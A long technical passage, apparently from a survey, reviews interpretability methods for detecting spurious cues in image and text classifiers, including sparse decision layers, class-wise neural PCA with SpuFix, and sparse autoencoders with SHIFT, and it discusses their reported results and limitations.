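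Wong and colleagues write that sparse layers with fewer than ten features per class even improved the toxicity classifiers. Among the layers they selected, only one, for insults, did so. The other 11 results for the two classifiers got worse, by up to 8.5 points.

### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

The sparse layer was most useful for text. In Toxic-BERT, it revealed a known bias that a short list of the dense layer's features mostly did not show. Other researchers had measured this bias by collecting labels for comments that mention particular groups, but inspecting a sparse layer's word clouds doesn't require those labels.

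Debiased-BERT was a better test, because its developers believed they had reduced the bias. In its sparse layer, identity words no longer stood out as evidence for toxicity. But they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that count against toxicity, so the debiasing had apparently reversed the bias.

Wong and colleagues confirmed this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse version had classified correctly, which changed the prediction to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. The test has two weaknesses. In the examples they print, the scores start at 0.51 or 0.52 and anything below 0.5 counts as non-toxic, so a small change is enough to flip the prediction. They also don't report what happens after adding a neutral word, such as "furniture". Still, the effect went in the direction the word clouds indicated, which a chance sensitivity to added words would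 not fully explain.

They ran a related test on film reviews, where they replaced a word with one that has the opposite effect on the same feature. For example, changing "likable" to "irritating" lowered a review's score from 0.73 to 0.34. Such substitutions reversed 73.1% of the sparse layer's predictions and 52.2% of the dense layer's. With a sparse decision layer, a feature's word cloud is therefore a better guide to what will change a prediction.

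### Errors caused by a single feature

With few features per class, a developer can also ask which one caused a particular mistake. For a photograph whose correct class is l but which the network assigns to p, Wong and colleagues calculate

γ_j = (w_pj − w_lj) φ_j(x)

for each feature j. This is the amount by which the feature favours the wrong class over the right one.

Suppose the small otter network is given a photograph of a badger in a stream, with feature values of 2 for the snout, 2 for stripes and 2.5 for water. It outputs scores of 4.75 for "otter" and 3.6 for "badger", so it misclassifies the photograph. The feature contributions γ_j are 0.4 for the snout, −5 for stripes and 6.25 for water. Setting the water feature to zero changes the scores to 1.0 and 6.1, which corrects the prediction.

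In a robust ResNet-50 with a sparse layer, removing the feature with the highest γ_j corrected 26% of the errors, or 5,673 photographs. The paper's main text gives the share as over 30%, without specifying the network.

To test whether people could see the responsible pattern, the researchers showed annotators 1,330 of these photographs without class names. Each came with visualisations of the feature that most favoured the correct class and a second feature, which was either the one responsible for the error or a random one. Annotators said the second feature matched the photograph in 70.7% of cases when it was responsible for the error and 16.6% when it was random. They considered it a better match than the first feature in 60.1% of cases when it was responsible and 10.6% when it was random.

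So the network was usually responding to something visible, which a developer can then try to correct. In one case, the researchers suggest adding training photographs of maracas without red tips. But a random feature is an easy comparison, because it is often inactive on the photograph. A harder comparison would have used another active feature unrelated to the error.

The sparse layer also helps explain why the network confuses certain pairs of classes. The more features two classes share, the more often the network confuses them. For example, it confuses "pier" and "suspension bridge" in 16% of cases in one direction and 24% in the other, and a developer can inspect their shared features to see why.

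### Do the findings apply to the original network?

Replacing a network's dense decision layer with a sparse one produces a different classifier. If a company deploys the dense version, cues found in the sparse version may not affect the deployed network's predictions, and that network may use cues that the sparse version dropped.

The two versions share all their deep features, so if the sparse layer relies on a feature that responds to water, the original network detects water too. However, their predictions can depend on that feature to different degrees. The sparse layer has to put more weight on the few features it keeps, so it probably exaggerates the importance of some cues. This may be why adding a fence or water to photographs consistently changed the sparse layer's predictions but only sometimes changed the dense layer's.

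Refitting also trains the sparse layer on the correct labels rather than on the dense layer's predictions. Two layers with similar accuracy may classify different photographs correctly, and even where they agree, they may rely on different features. A sparse layer trained to imitate the dense layer's outputs might be a better guide to how the dense layer works.

The toxicity classifier provides direct evidence that cues found in the sparse version can transfer to the standard one. With "christianity" added, the standard Debiased-BERT classified 62.2% of the same toxic sentences as non-toxic. The researchers selected sentences that the sparse version had classified correctly, so the standard version may have misclassified a few even without the added word. Its accuracy was 91.6%, so it can't have misclassified many, and the added word probably caused most of the errors. Inspecting the dense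 layer had not made this sensitivity obvious.

*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) provides further evidence, although its experiments had a different purpose. They used TravelingBirds, a dataset of 200 bird species in which each species has its own background during training but not in the test. A dense ResNet-50 scored 39.4%, compared with 86.7% on the original bird photographs. With a layer refitted by glm-saga to use at most five features per class, the scores were 36.0% and 77.7%. Both versions were a little less than half as accurate on TravelingBirds as on the original photographs, so the refitted layer seems to have kept most of the reliance on backgrounds. These are averages, so they don't show that the two layers use the same background for each species.

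A cue found in the sparse layer is a good candidate for the dense network, but developers still need to test it there, for example with photographs of the cue alone. The absence of a cue from the sparse layer is much weaker evidence that the dense network ignores it, because the dense layer may still use it through hundreds of small weights. Developers can avoid both problems by deploying the sparse version. On ImageNet, this would lower a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.8 points, which seems acceptable when a wrong prediction could do harm.

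Refitting the decision layer does not separate patterns that are mixed within a feature. A feature that responds to both columns and foliage will still respond to both under a sparse layer. The solver can select less mixed features only where the network already has them.

### Retraining the features for a sparse layer

At five features per class, refitting the decision layer alone lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 58.0%. Later methods recover most of this loss by retraining the features, and they also reduce the total number of features to 50.

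The SLDD-Model, the first of these, uses glm-saga to assign about five of the 50 features to each class. It then fixes the decision layer and trains the rest of the network to suit it. Its successor, Q-SENN, also keeps only the largest weights, five per class on average, and replaces each with α or −α, where α is the average absolute value of the weights it keeps (not the α of the elastic net). A feature then counts for a class, against it or not at all. Q-SENN repeats the assignment and retraining several times.

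*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) also removes the negative weights. A single optimisation, which takes about 11 hours for ImageNet, chooses the 50 features and assigns exactly five of them to each class. It favours features that correlate with their classes and avoids features that resemble each other. The score of a class is the sum of its five features.

The table gives percentage accuracy with a ResNet-50. The TravelingBirds results come from the Q-SENN study and the others from the QPM study, which prepared its bird photographs differently.

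| Method | Features per class | Birds | Cars | ImageNet | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 | 39.4 |
| Refitted layer | 5 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 | 36.0 |
| SLDD-Model | 5 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| Q-SENN | 5 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 | 67.3 |
| QPM | 5 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 | Not in the Q-SENN study |

QPM makes it easy to compare two classes. Its representations of a Rottweiler and a Doberman share four features and differ only in one, which is for the head. In one example, the network classifies a Doberman whose head is out of view as a Rottweiler, as a reader comparing the two sets of features would expect.

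On TravelingBirds, Q-SENN is 27.9 points more accurate than the dense network. The researchers attribute this to features being shared by many species, which keeps them from specialising in the background of one. The SLDD-Model already achieved most of the improvement, so that part doesn't depend on Q-SENN's simplified weights or repeated assignment.

This explanation also suggests a limit, because many classes often share a natural cue, whereas each species in TravelingBirds has its own artificial background. Water appears in images of otters, beavers and ducks, so a network with 50 shared features could well use one of them for water. Retraining also changes the features, so inspecting Q-SENN reveals little about which cues the original dense network used.

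Norrenbrock and colleagues also counted the patterns in each feature and found that the features remain polysemantic. Two further successors keep the same basic design. *CHiQPM* (2025) ignores negative feature values, so a feature can only count in favour of a class, and *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the method to a vision foundation model.

### Limiting the number of named concepts

Concept bottleneck models first score a photograph on a list of named concepts, such as "whiskers" or "webbed feet", and a linear layer then predicts the class from those scores alone. If the names are accurate, a developer can look for background cues by reading the list.

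Concept names can be misleading when each class uses many concepts. Even random concepts give high accuracy if there are enough of them, so *VLG-CBM* (2024) introduced a measure called the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) compares real and random concepts on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. An ordinary linear layer on the original features scored 77.5%. With about 184 effective concepts, those of an established method, LaBo, scored 71.0% and random ones scored 68.5%, so the meaning of the concepts added only 2.5 points. The paper's own hierarchical model used about 55 effective concepts and scored 72.3% with real concepts and 62.0% with random ones, a difference of 10.3 points.

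A strict limit on concepts makes their names more likely to matter, but it can lower accuracy a lot. With ten concepts, the method in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reached 34.6% on ImageNet, more than double its baseline. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports that making a standard model sparse, with about 30 effective concepts, lowered its accuracy considerably. Smaller tasks are easier. With a small, selected set of concepts, *AnyBottle* (2026) matched the original network's accuracy on most of six datasets and came within two points on two others.

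Q-SENN does far better on ImageNet with five features per class because it can learn any features that help, but someone then has to work out what those features are.

The limit can also apply to each decision instead of each class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) counts how many concepts are needed to explain a prediction, based on weight times activation. A class may then use many concepts, as long as about five account for most predictions. This keeps rare but decisive cues, like the fish in the otter's paws, that a limit of five per class might remove. But each class then has a longer list of concepts, so a developer has more to inspect before deployment.

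### Pruning for one photograph

*SPADE* (2023) leaves the deployed network dense. For each photograph, it makes a temporary copy of the network, prunes the connections that matter little for that photograph, and applies heatmaps or feature visualisation to the copy. The original network still makes the predictions, so its accuracy doesn't change.

In a user study, people identified the image region that influenced the network's output in 69.8% of cases with SPADE and 56.7% without it. The fastest version takes about three seconds per photograph on a ResNet-50, so all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs would take around 42 hours. SPADE's main drawback is that it explains one photograph at a time. For example, if none of the photographs a developer chooses contains the charity's logo, SPADE can't reveal that the network uses it.

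### Sparse weights throughout the network

All the methods above that change the deployed classifier make its decision layer sparse but leave the layers that compute the features dense. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) extended sparsity to every layer. The OpenAI team trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

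For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of internal numbers and connecting weights that could still perform it. They froze everything outside this circuit at its average value. The circuits of sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of dense models with the same overall performance. For instance, the circuit that decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark needed nine connections.

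Cues found in a sparse model may transfer to dense ones. A circuit in a sparse model counted nested brackets by averaging over the text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would cause errors. It did, both in that model and in dense models of similar ability. The researchers also trained "bridges" that translate between the internal activity of a sparse and a dense model. They could sometimes change the dense model's output in the expected way by editing the sparse one.

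These models need far more computation than a sparse decision layer. They take 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable ability, and some of their internal numbers still mix several concepts. They were also hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

Small circuits can also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the main result, but then applied the same search to a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned the task. In other circuits, some nodes had a different role than in the full model. This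 is a problem with the search for circuits, not necessarily with sparse training.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids the search by testing single weights. The method removes one weight at a time, has a language model describe the text where its removal made a difference, and checks the description on new text. Descriptions held up for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training helps, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that passes the test.

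For image classifiers, the closest evidence is less encouraging. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a trained vision transformer, retrained it to recover accuracy, and extracted circuits for 100 ImageNet classes. The average class circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense network and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned networks. Zhang pruned the network after dense training, so training an image classifier with sparse weights from the start might still work better.

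## Splitting shared features into separate directions

Refitting the decision layer changes the classifier, but its mixed features still respond to several patterns. Another approach keeps the dense network and shows annotators combinations of features that rise and fall together, rather than single deep features. The hope is that each combination corresponds to one pattern, such as water. A combination assigns one number to each feature, so it can be treated as a direction in the space of feature values.

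### Class-wise neural PCA

Neuhaus and colleagues found their harmful cues with a version of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. They run it separately for each class and call it class-wise neural PCA. It begins by multiplying each feature by the class's own weight:

ψ_kj(x) = w_kj φ_j(x)

The class score is the sum of these weighted features plus the bias. Because of the weighting, a feature affects the analysis only to the extent that the class score depends on it.

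The next step is to average the weighted features over the training photographs of the class, which gives ψ̄_k, and to calculate how they vary around this average:

C_k = Σ_i (ψ_k(x_i) − ψ̄_k)(ψ_k(x_i) − ψ̄_k)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of this matrix, v_1, v_2 and so on, are perpendicular directions of length 1, in order from the greatest variance to the least. They form a complete set of axes, so the difference between any photograph and the average is a sum of steps along them:

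ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k = Σ_l ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩ v_l

The angle brackets multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Adding up the entries on both sides turns this into a formula for the class score:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + Σ_j ψ̄_kj + b_k, where α_l(x) = (Σ_j v_lj) · ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩

The average and the bias are the same for every photograph. α_l(x) is how many points component l adds to the score of photograph x, compared with an average photograph of the class. The formula is exact, so it describes the dense network itself rather than a simplified copy.

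### An example with two features

Suppose the class "otter" has a bias of 0 and two features, each with a weight of 1. The first feature averages 3 across the charity's four photographs, and the second averages 2. PCA finds the directions v_1 = (0.8, 0.6) and v_2 = (−0.6, 0.8).

| Photograph | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | α_1 | α_2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River, facing the camera | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
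| River, facing away | 5.3 | 3.1 | 3.5 | −0.1 | 8.4 |
| Bank, facing the camera | 0.7 | 0.9 | −3.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Bank, facing away | 1.3 | 0.1 | −3.5 | −0.1 | 1.4 |

In every row, the score is 5 (the sum of the two averages) plus the two contributions. An annotator who looked at the features one at a time would see the river photographs first for both features. By contrast, the first component depends only on the river, and the second only on which way the otter is facing. The second component hardly affects the score because the entries of v_2 add up to 0.2.

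PCA also handles weights that offset one another. In the earlier example, two water features always have the same value t and have weights of 3 and −2, so the weighted features are 3t and −2t. These vary along a single direction, whose contribution rises by one point for each unit of t, which is the true effect of the water. Similarly, if hundreds of features each respond slightly to water, PCA can combine their small weights into one component.

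PCA may not separate two patterns if they vary along directions that aren't perpendicular, or if they vary by similar amounts. It also measures only differences between photographs. If every otter photograph contained the same amount of water, the water's contribution would be part of the average, and no component would show it. Singla and Feizi's ranking, which uses a feature's average contribution, could still place that water feature first, so a developer could reasonably use both methods.

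### From 2,048 components to ten

A network with 2,048 deep features has 2,048 components per class, but the variance falls quickly across them. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 with the most variance and synthesised an image for each. They started from a plain grey image and changed it within a fixed limit (ε = 30) to maximise α_l. Any pattern that appears on the grey image comes from the network, whereas a feature attack starts from a photograph that may already contain the pattern. Synthesising these images requires a robust model.

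They then calculated the probability the network assigned to the class for each synthetic image, and kept the ten components whose images had the highest probability. The optimisation raises only one component's contribution, not the probability, so if an image looks like a bird feeder and the network confidently predicts "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough to produce the prediction. The selection therefore favours harmful cues. It may discard a cue that matters only in combination with the object, such as a water feature that raises the score of a visible otter but never produces the prediction by itself.

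For each component, the labeller saw the synthetic image and the five training photographs of the class with the highest α_l, with heatmaps for all six. The labeller marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

1. The synthetic image mainly shows something that does not belong to the class.
2. The five photographs consistently show the same thing.
3. The heatmaps fall mostly outside the class object.

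Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The labeller marked 337 of the 10,000 components as spurious. A second person checked these and removed any they disagreed with, which left 322 in 233 classes.

The second check makes false alarms less likely, but it could not catch cues the first labeller had missed, because the second person reviewed only the components already marked. Labelling was also quick partly because the selection was automatic. The program had synthesised 128,000 images before anyone looked at the ten per class.

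### Components and single neurons compared

To compare the methods directly, Neuhaus and colleagues applied neural PCA to the same robust ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi had used. For "hummingbird", the top five single features showed similar groups of photographs and missed the bird feeder. The top five components showed more varied groups, including one with the feeder. This fits the method, because the components must be perpendicular, whereas several single features can respond to the same thing.

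They report the same tendency across classes, and say they would find more spurious features than Singla and Feizi if they applied the looser criteria to the top five components. This is a fairer comparison because the network and the number of candidates are the same. However, the people who developed the method made this judgement themselves, and no separate annotators judged both sets blind.

The published totals, 322 harmful cues and 630 spurious features, can't be used to judge which method is better, because the studies also differed in their networks, criteria and number of candidates per class. Neuhaus and colleagues used stricter criteria, which would lower their total, but they also considered more candidates per class, which would raise it.

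### SpuFix: removing a component's positive contribution

Because the components add up to the class score, a developer can correct the score without retraining the network. SpuFix, the method that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, subtracts the contribution of each spurious component whenever it is positive:

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ_{l∈S_k} max(α_l(x), 0)

S_k is the set of spurious components for class k. In the otter example, the river component adds 3.5 points to the first photograph's score, so SpuFix lowers that score from 8.6 to 5.1. The photograph of the otter facing the camera on the bank keeps its score of 1.6, because SpuFix does not change negative contributions. The correction makes the network less likely to label an empty river "otter", but it does not help the network recognize an otter that it misses on land.

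The correction can be transferred to another network by finding the direction in that network's weighted features that varies most closely with α_l over the same training photographs. The table shows the effect on ImageNet accuracy and on the average AUC for Spurious ImageNet, the dataset of cues photographed without their objects.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
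|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used for labelling | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Robust ResNet-50 from Salient ImageNet | 57.9% | 57.2% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA-G | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The robust network lost 0.6 points of accuracy, which Neuhaus and colleagues consider a good sign. For classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", the cropped test photograph often doesn't show the object, so the network had been using the cue to get the right answer.

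SpuFix helped the stronger networks much less. Their smaller room for improvement can't be the only reason, since ConvNeXt-L started at 0.803 and gained only 0.016. The two robust networks gained over 0.11, so the transferred direction probably captures a cue better when the second network resembles the first.

The test also favours SpuFix, because the researchers used the same components to choose the photographs and to make the correction. They therefore collected ten photographs for each of three cues without using the components or any network's predictions. With SpuFix, the number of these photographs that the robust network assigned to the cue's class fell from six to three for bird feeders, from eight to four for the buildings and canals around gondolas, and from seven to none for US flags. These samples are small, but they suggest that the improvement isn't just a result of how the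 researchers chose the photographs.

### Sparse autoencoders

PCA cannot find more directions than there are deep features. If a layer packs three patterns into two features, as in the earlier example with whiskers, snow and water, PCA's two perpendicular components cannot represent each pattern separately. A sparse autoencoder can give each pattern its own direction because its dictionary has more entries than the layer has features.

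The autoencoder takes the layer's activity, a list of numbers a, and approximates it as a weighted sum of dictionary directions:

â = Σ_i z_i d_i + c

Each d_i is a direction of length 1, z_i is how active entry i is, and c is a constant list. In the basic version, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

averaged over many inputs. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the same penalty on absolute values that produces zeros in a sparse decision layer, but here it applies to the activity on each input and not to the weights of a class. Each input therefore activates only some of the entries. Another version, TopK, drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest activities. Fixing the length of each direction matters, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making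 the directions longer and the activities smaller.

The penalty explains why entries tend to have one meaning. In the earlier example, whiskers produce the values (1, 0), snow (0, 1) and water (0.7, 0.7). If the dictionary has entries only for whiskers and snow, describing water takes activities of 0.7 and 0.7, which add up to 1.4. A third entry in water's direction describes it with a single activity of 0.99. If water is common in the data, adding this entry lowers the penalty, and an annotator can then inspect water separately from whiskers and snow.

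In this example, the method can go wrong when a photograph contains both whiskers and snow, which together produce (1, 1). The whiskers and snow entries describe these values with a total activity of 2, but the water entry alone describes them with an activity of 1.41. The autoencoder would therefore use the water entry even though the photograph contains no water. It can't distinguish whiskers and snow from water here because the layer gives both the same values.

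According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), without further assumptions, methods that learn only by reconstructing activity also cannot reliably separate patterns that always occur together. If every otter in the training photographs is in water, one entry may represent both otters and water. Training the autoencoder on a wider collection that includes ducks on water and otters in zoos should help, provided that the network itself represents otters and water separately.

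People rate dictionary entries as easier to understand than single neurons. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers rated 640 randomly chosen visualisations per layer without knowing which showed neurons and which showed dictionary entries. They and 16 people from outside the field judged the entries significantly more interpretable in every layer. However, these ratings don't test whether people can predict what an entry responds to.

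### A larger dictionary means more to label

Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many entries as the layer had dimensions. At that ratio, a dictionary for the 2,048 deep features of a ResNet-50 would have 131,072 entries. Even if every entry had one clear meaning, describing them all once at 4.5 seconds each would take about 164 hours, compared with two and a half hours for the original features. With 1,000 classes, the dictionary would also produce 131 million class–entry pairs.

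Sparsity should reduce this work, since only the active entries matter for a given photograph, but image models can still have many of them. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used autoencoders that expanded 768 numbers into 49,152 entries. They found 300 to 700 active entries for each patch of an image, compared with 20 to 50 for each piece of text in GPT-2, a language model. Showing every active entry for every patch would overwhelm an annotator. Researchers can instead have a language model describe the entries or show people only those that affect the decision.

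### SHIFT: a person chooses what the classifier may not use

Marks and colleagues used the second approach in SHIFT, where a person judges a short list of entries and removes those irrelevant to the task. They tested it on a classifier that used a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was male and every nurse was female, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

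The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each dictionary entry were zero, and keep the entries with the largest effects.
2. Show a person the texts that activate each of these entries most, and the words that the entry makes more or less likely.
3. Set the entries that the person judges irrelevant to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

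The first step left 67 entries. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For gender, 50% is ideal because the classifier's answers then no longer depend on gender. The last column gives the accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups.

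| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 entries chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

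SHIFT with retraining performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using such data itself. Choosing entries by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels. The researchers tried the same procedure with single neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. In SHIFT, a person reads each entry and decides whether the task needs it, so these results are the best evidence that splitting features helps people find spurious cues.

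The test was still easier than a real search. The researchers had created the bias, so they knew that gender was the cue when they judged the entries. The classifier had only two classes, and words such as "she" make gender easy to recognise in text. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and a cue in that remainder would not appear on the list.

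*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders by replacing the person with a language model. Marks and colleagues had trained autoencoders at many points in the network, but this team found that a single autoencoder of a newer type could also give good results.

### Sparse autoencoders on image models

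Joseph and colleagues used dictionary entries to reduce CLIP's reliance on known cues. On Waterbirds, they divided the training photographs by whether the background was water or land, selected the entries that were more active for one background, and set them to zero. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task was to classify gender and the cue was blond hair. They treated each layer separately and used validation photographs to choose the threshold for selecting entries.

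In the best layer for each dataset, accuracy on the worst group rose from 22.43% to 24.61% on Waterbirds and from 77.78% to 81.11% on CelebA. Allowing a loss of up to 4% in the other groups raised it to 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.67% on CelebA. Removing CLIP's own neurons in the same way did not improve the worst group on Waterbirds in any layer. The entries therefore separate the background better than neurons do, but the best version still misclassified almost two thirds of the photographs in the worst Waterbirds group.

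The best layers for Waterbirds came earlier in the network than those for CelebA. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a cue spread across the image, such as a background, mixes with other patterns as it passes through the network, while a cue confined to one area, such as hair, stays separable for longer. If so, annotators who inspect only the last layer are working where backgrounds are hardest to isolate. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on two datasets.

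Removing cues this way requires labels marking which photographs contain them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* comes closer to human inspection. The researchers trained autoencoders on every layer of a vision transformer and traced which entries contributed most to a class score. They examined one photograph from each of seven ImageNet classes with known cues. Each photograph contained its class's cue, and they found the cue in all seven. For "freight car", the class entry in a late layer depended on three earlier entries, for graffiti, containers and wheels.

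They then set the spurious entry to zero. The average AUC on the test from Neuhaus and colleagues rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy hardly changed (84.9% before and 84.8% after). SpuFix, which analyses all the training photographs of a class, reached 0.917. The entry was found in a single photograph, yet zeroing it did nearly as well, which suggests that the entry represents the cue throughout the class.

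However, the researchers knew which cues to expect and chose photographs that contained them. The experiment shows that a dictionary can contain an entry for graffiti, but not that someone who didn't already know about the problem would have noticed it. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports a search that needs no annotator, but its examples, "freight car" and "hummingbird", are also classes with known cues.

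### Evidence against sparse autoencoders

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that an explanation is useful for evaluating a model only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and give them a "maybe" on the other two. They cite several negative results, including that changing an entry's activity can have very different effects on different inputs, and that an entry can lose its meaning when the data change. In one case, an entry for refusing requests, found by training an autoencoder on chat conversations, did not generalise to ordinary web text.

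*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. Some classifiers used dictionary entries and others used the original activity. Adding the classifiers that used entries to a developer's set of tools did not improve results on average, whether data were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. When the researchers added wrong labels, entries also did no better than ordinary logistic regression. Lee and colleagues credit autoencoders with promise for scarce or corrupted data, but they cite an earlier account of this work, and the 2025 paper doesn't support that claim.

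Some entries did reveal spurious cues. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one entry separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mostly to punctuation. Inspection of the data showed that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. In another task, an entry for strings of numbers predicted whether a headline dated from the Obama administration, with an AUC of 0.78.

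Without the dictionary entry, Kantamneni and colleagues might never have looked at the last character. But ordinary logistic regression would have led them to the same cue, since it also responded most strongly to punctuation when they applied it to 2.8 million pieces of other text. They think the dictionary may have one advantage, because it can list many separate cues while a single classifier shows only the most important pattern. This could matter a lot for a class that relies on several background cues.

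Entries can also be narrower than they look. One seemed to detect mentions of a living room and had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase. Similarly, an entry that seems to represent water might detect only the calm rivers in the charity's photographs. If the developer removed that entry, the classifier could still rely on rough water.

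### Different dictionaries for the same network

A developer would probably train one autoencoder and inspect its entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much those entries depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. They trained autoencoders on the same activity in the same order and changed only these weights. They then paired the entries of two dictionaries so that partners were as similar as possible overall, and counted an entry as shared if it pointed in a similar direction to its partner (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

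For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained from different random starts shared only 30% of their entries. Smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Lee and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the entries depend on the training data, but the study used the same data each time. The result is more worrying than dependence on the data, because a developer who changes only the random start may get a different list.

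Many of the entries not shared between dictionaries still had good descriptions, so any one dictionary probably misses some patterns that a person could recognise. However, a dictionary without a single entry for a pattern may still represent it across several entries. Autoencoders that use the penalty on absolute values gave more consistent results than TopK ones.

More training data makes dictionaries more consistent. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million pieces of text. For one language model, the share of closely matching entries rose from 2% with 5 million pieces to 29% with 50 million. But the autoencoders did not consistently get better at removing a spurious correlation as the data increased. A dictionary can therefore do well at removing the correlation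 even if few of its entries would appear in another dictionary.

This matters more when searching for unknown cues than when removing a known one. To remove the graffiti cue, a developer needs only one dictionary with a usable graffiti entry. But a developer who finds no suspicious entries can't conclude that the network has no background cues, because another dictionary might have shown one. Training several dictionaries would help, but only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine for the same layer, about 35% of the entries in each still appeared in none of the others, and annotators would have to read all the entries.

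## Handing the inspection to AI models

Reading several dictionaries would take annotators far longer than reading the original deep features, so researchers have begun to use AI models for this work. A model can name the pattern a feature responds to, judge whether the pattern belongs to the class, and run experiments to see whether the network depends on it. The results are promising, but most come from tests on cues the researchers had planted or already knew about.

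### Two ways to replace the annotator

Wang and colleagues prefer to keep a person in their procedure, because someone who looks at the pictures learns what the network may rely on and can decide which cues it should ignore. For cases where cost matters more, they outline two ways to replace the person but report no results for either.

One approach uses a segmentation model, which outlines a named object in a photograph. A program compares the outline of the otter with a feature's heatmap and flags the feature as spurious if most of the highlighted pixels lie outside the otter. This should work for rippling water, but it would fail for a cue that falls on the object itself, such as gender in a photograph of a person at work.

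A flag also contains less information than a person's description. Wang and colleagues found that some features of a classifier that tells blond from brown hair in celebrity photographs focused on the face instead of the hair, which a segmentation model could have caught. But they also noticed that skin colour was much the same in all the photographs with the highest values, and different in those with the lowest. They concluded that the network may associate brown skin with brown hair, and would then tend to fail on blond people with brown skin.

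The other replacement starts from a written list of possible cues, such as "rippling water". CLIP scores how well each photograph matches each phrase. For each phrase, a program then compares the classifier's accuracy on the photographs that match best and worst, and drops the cue if accuracy doesn't differ. Testing another phrase takes almost no work, so the list can be long, but the method will find the charity's logo only if somebody lists it.

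### Naming a feature

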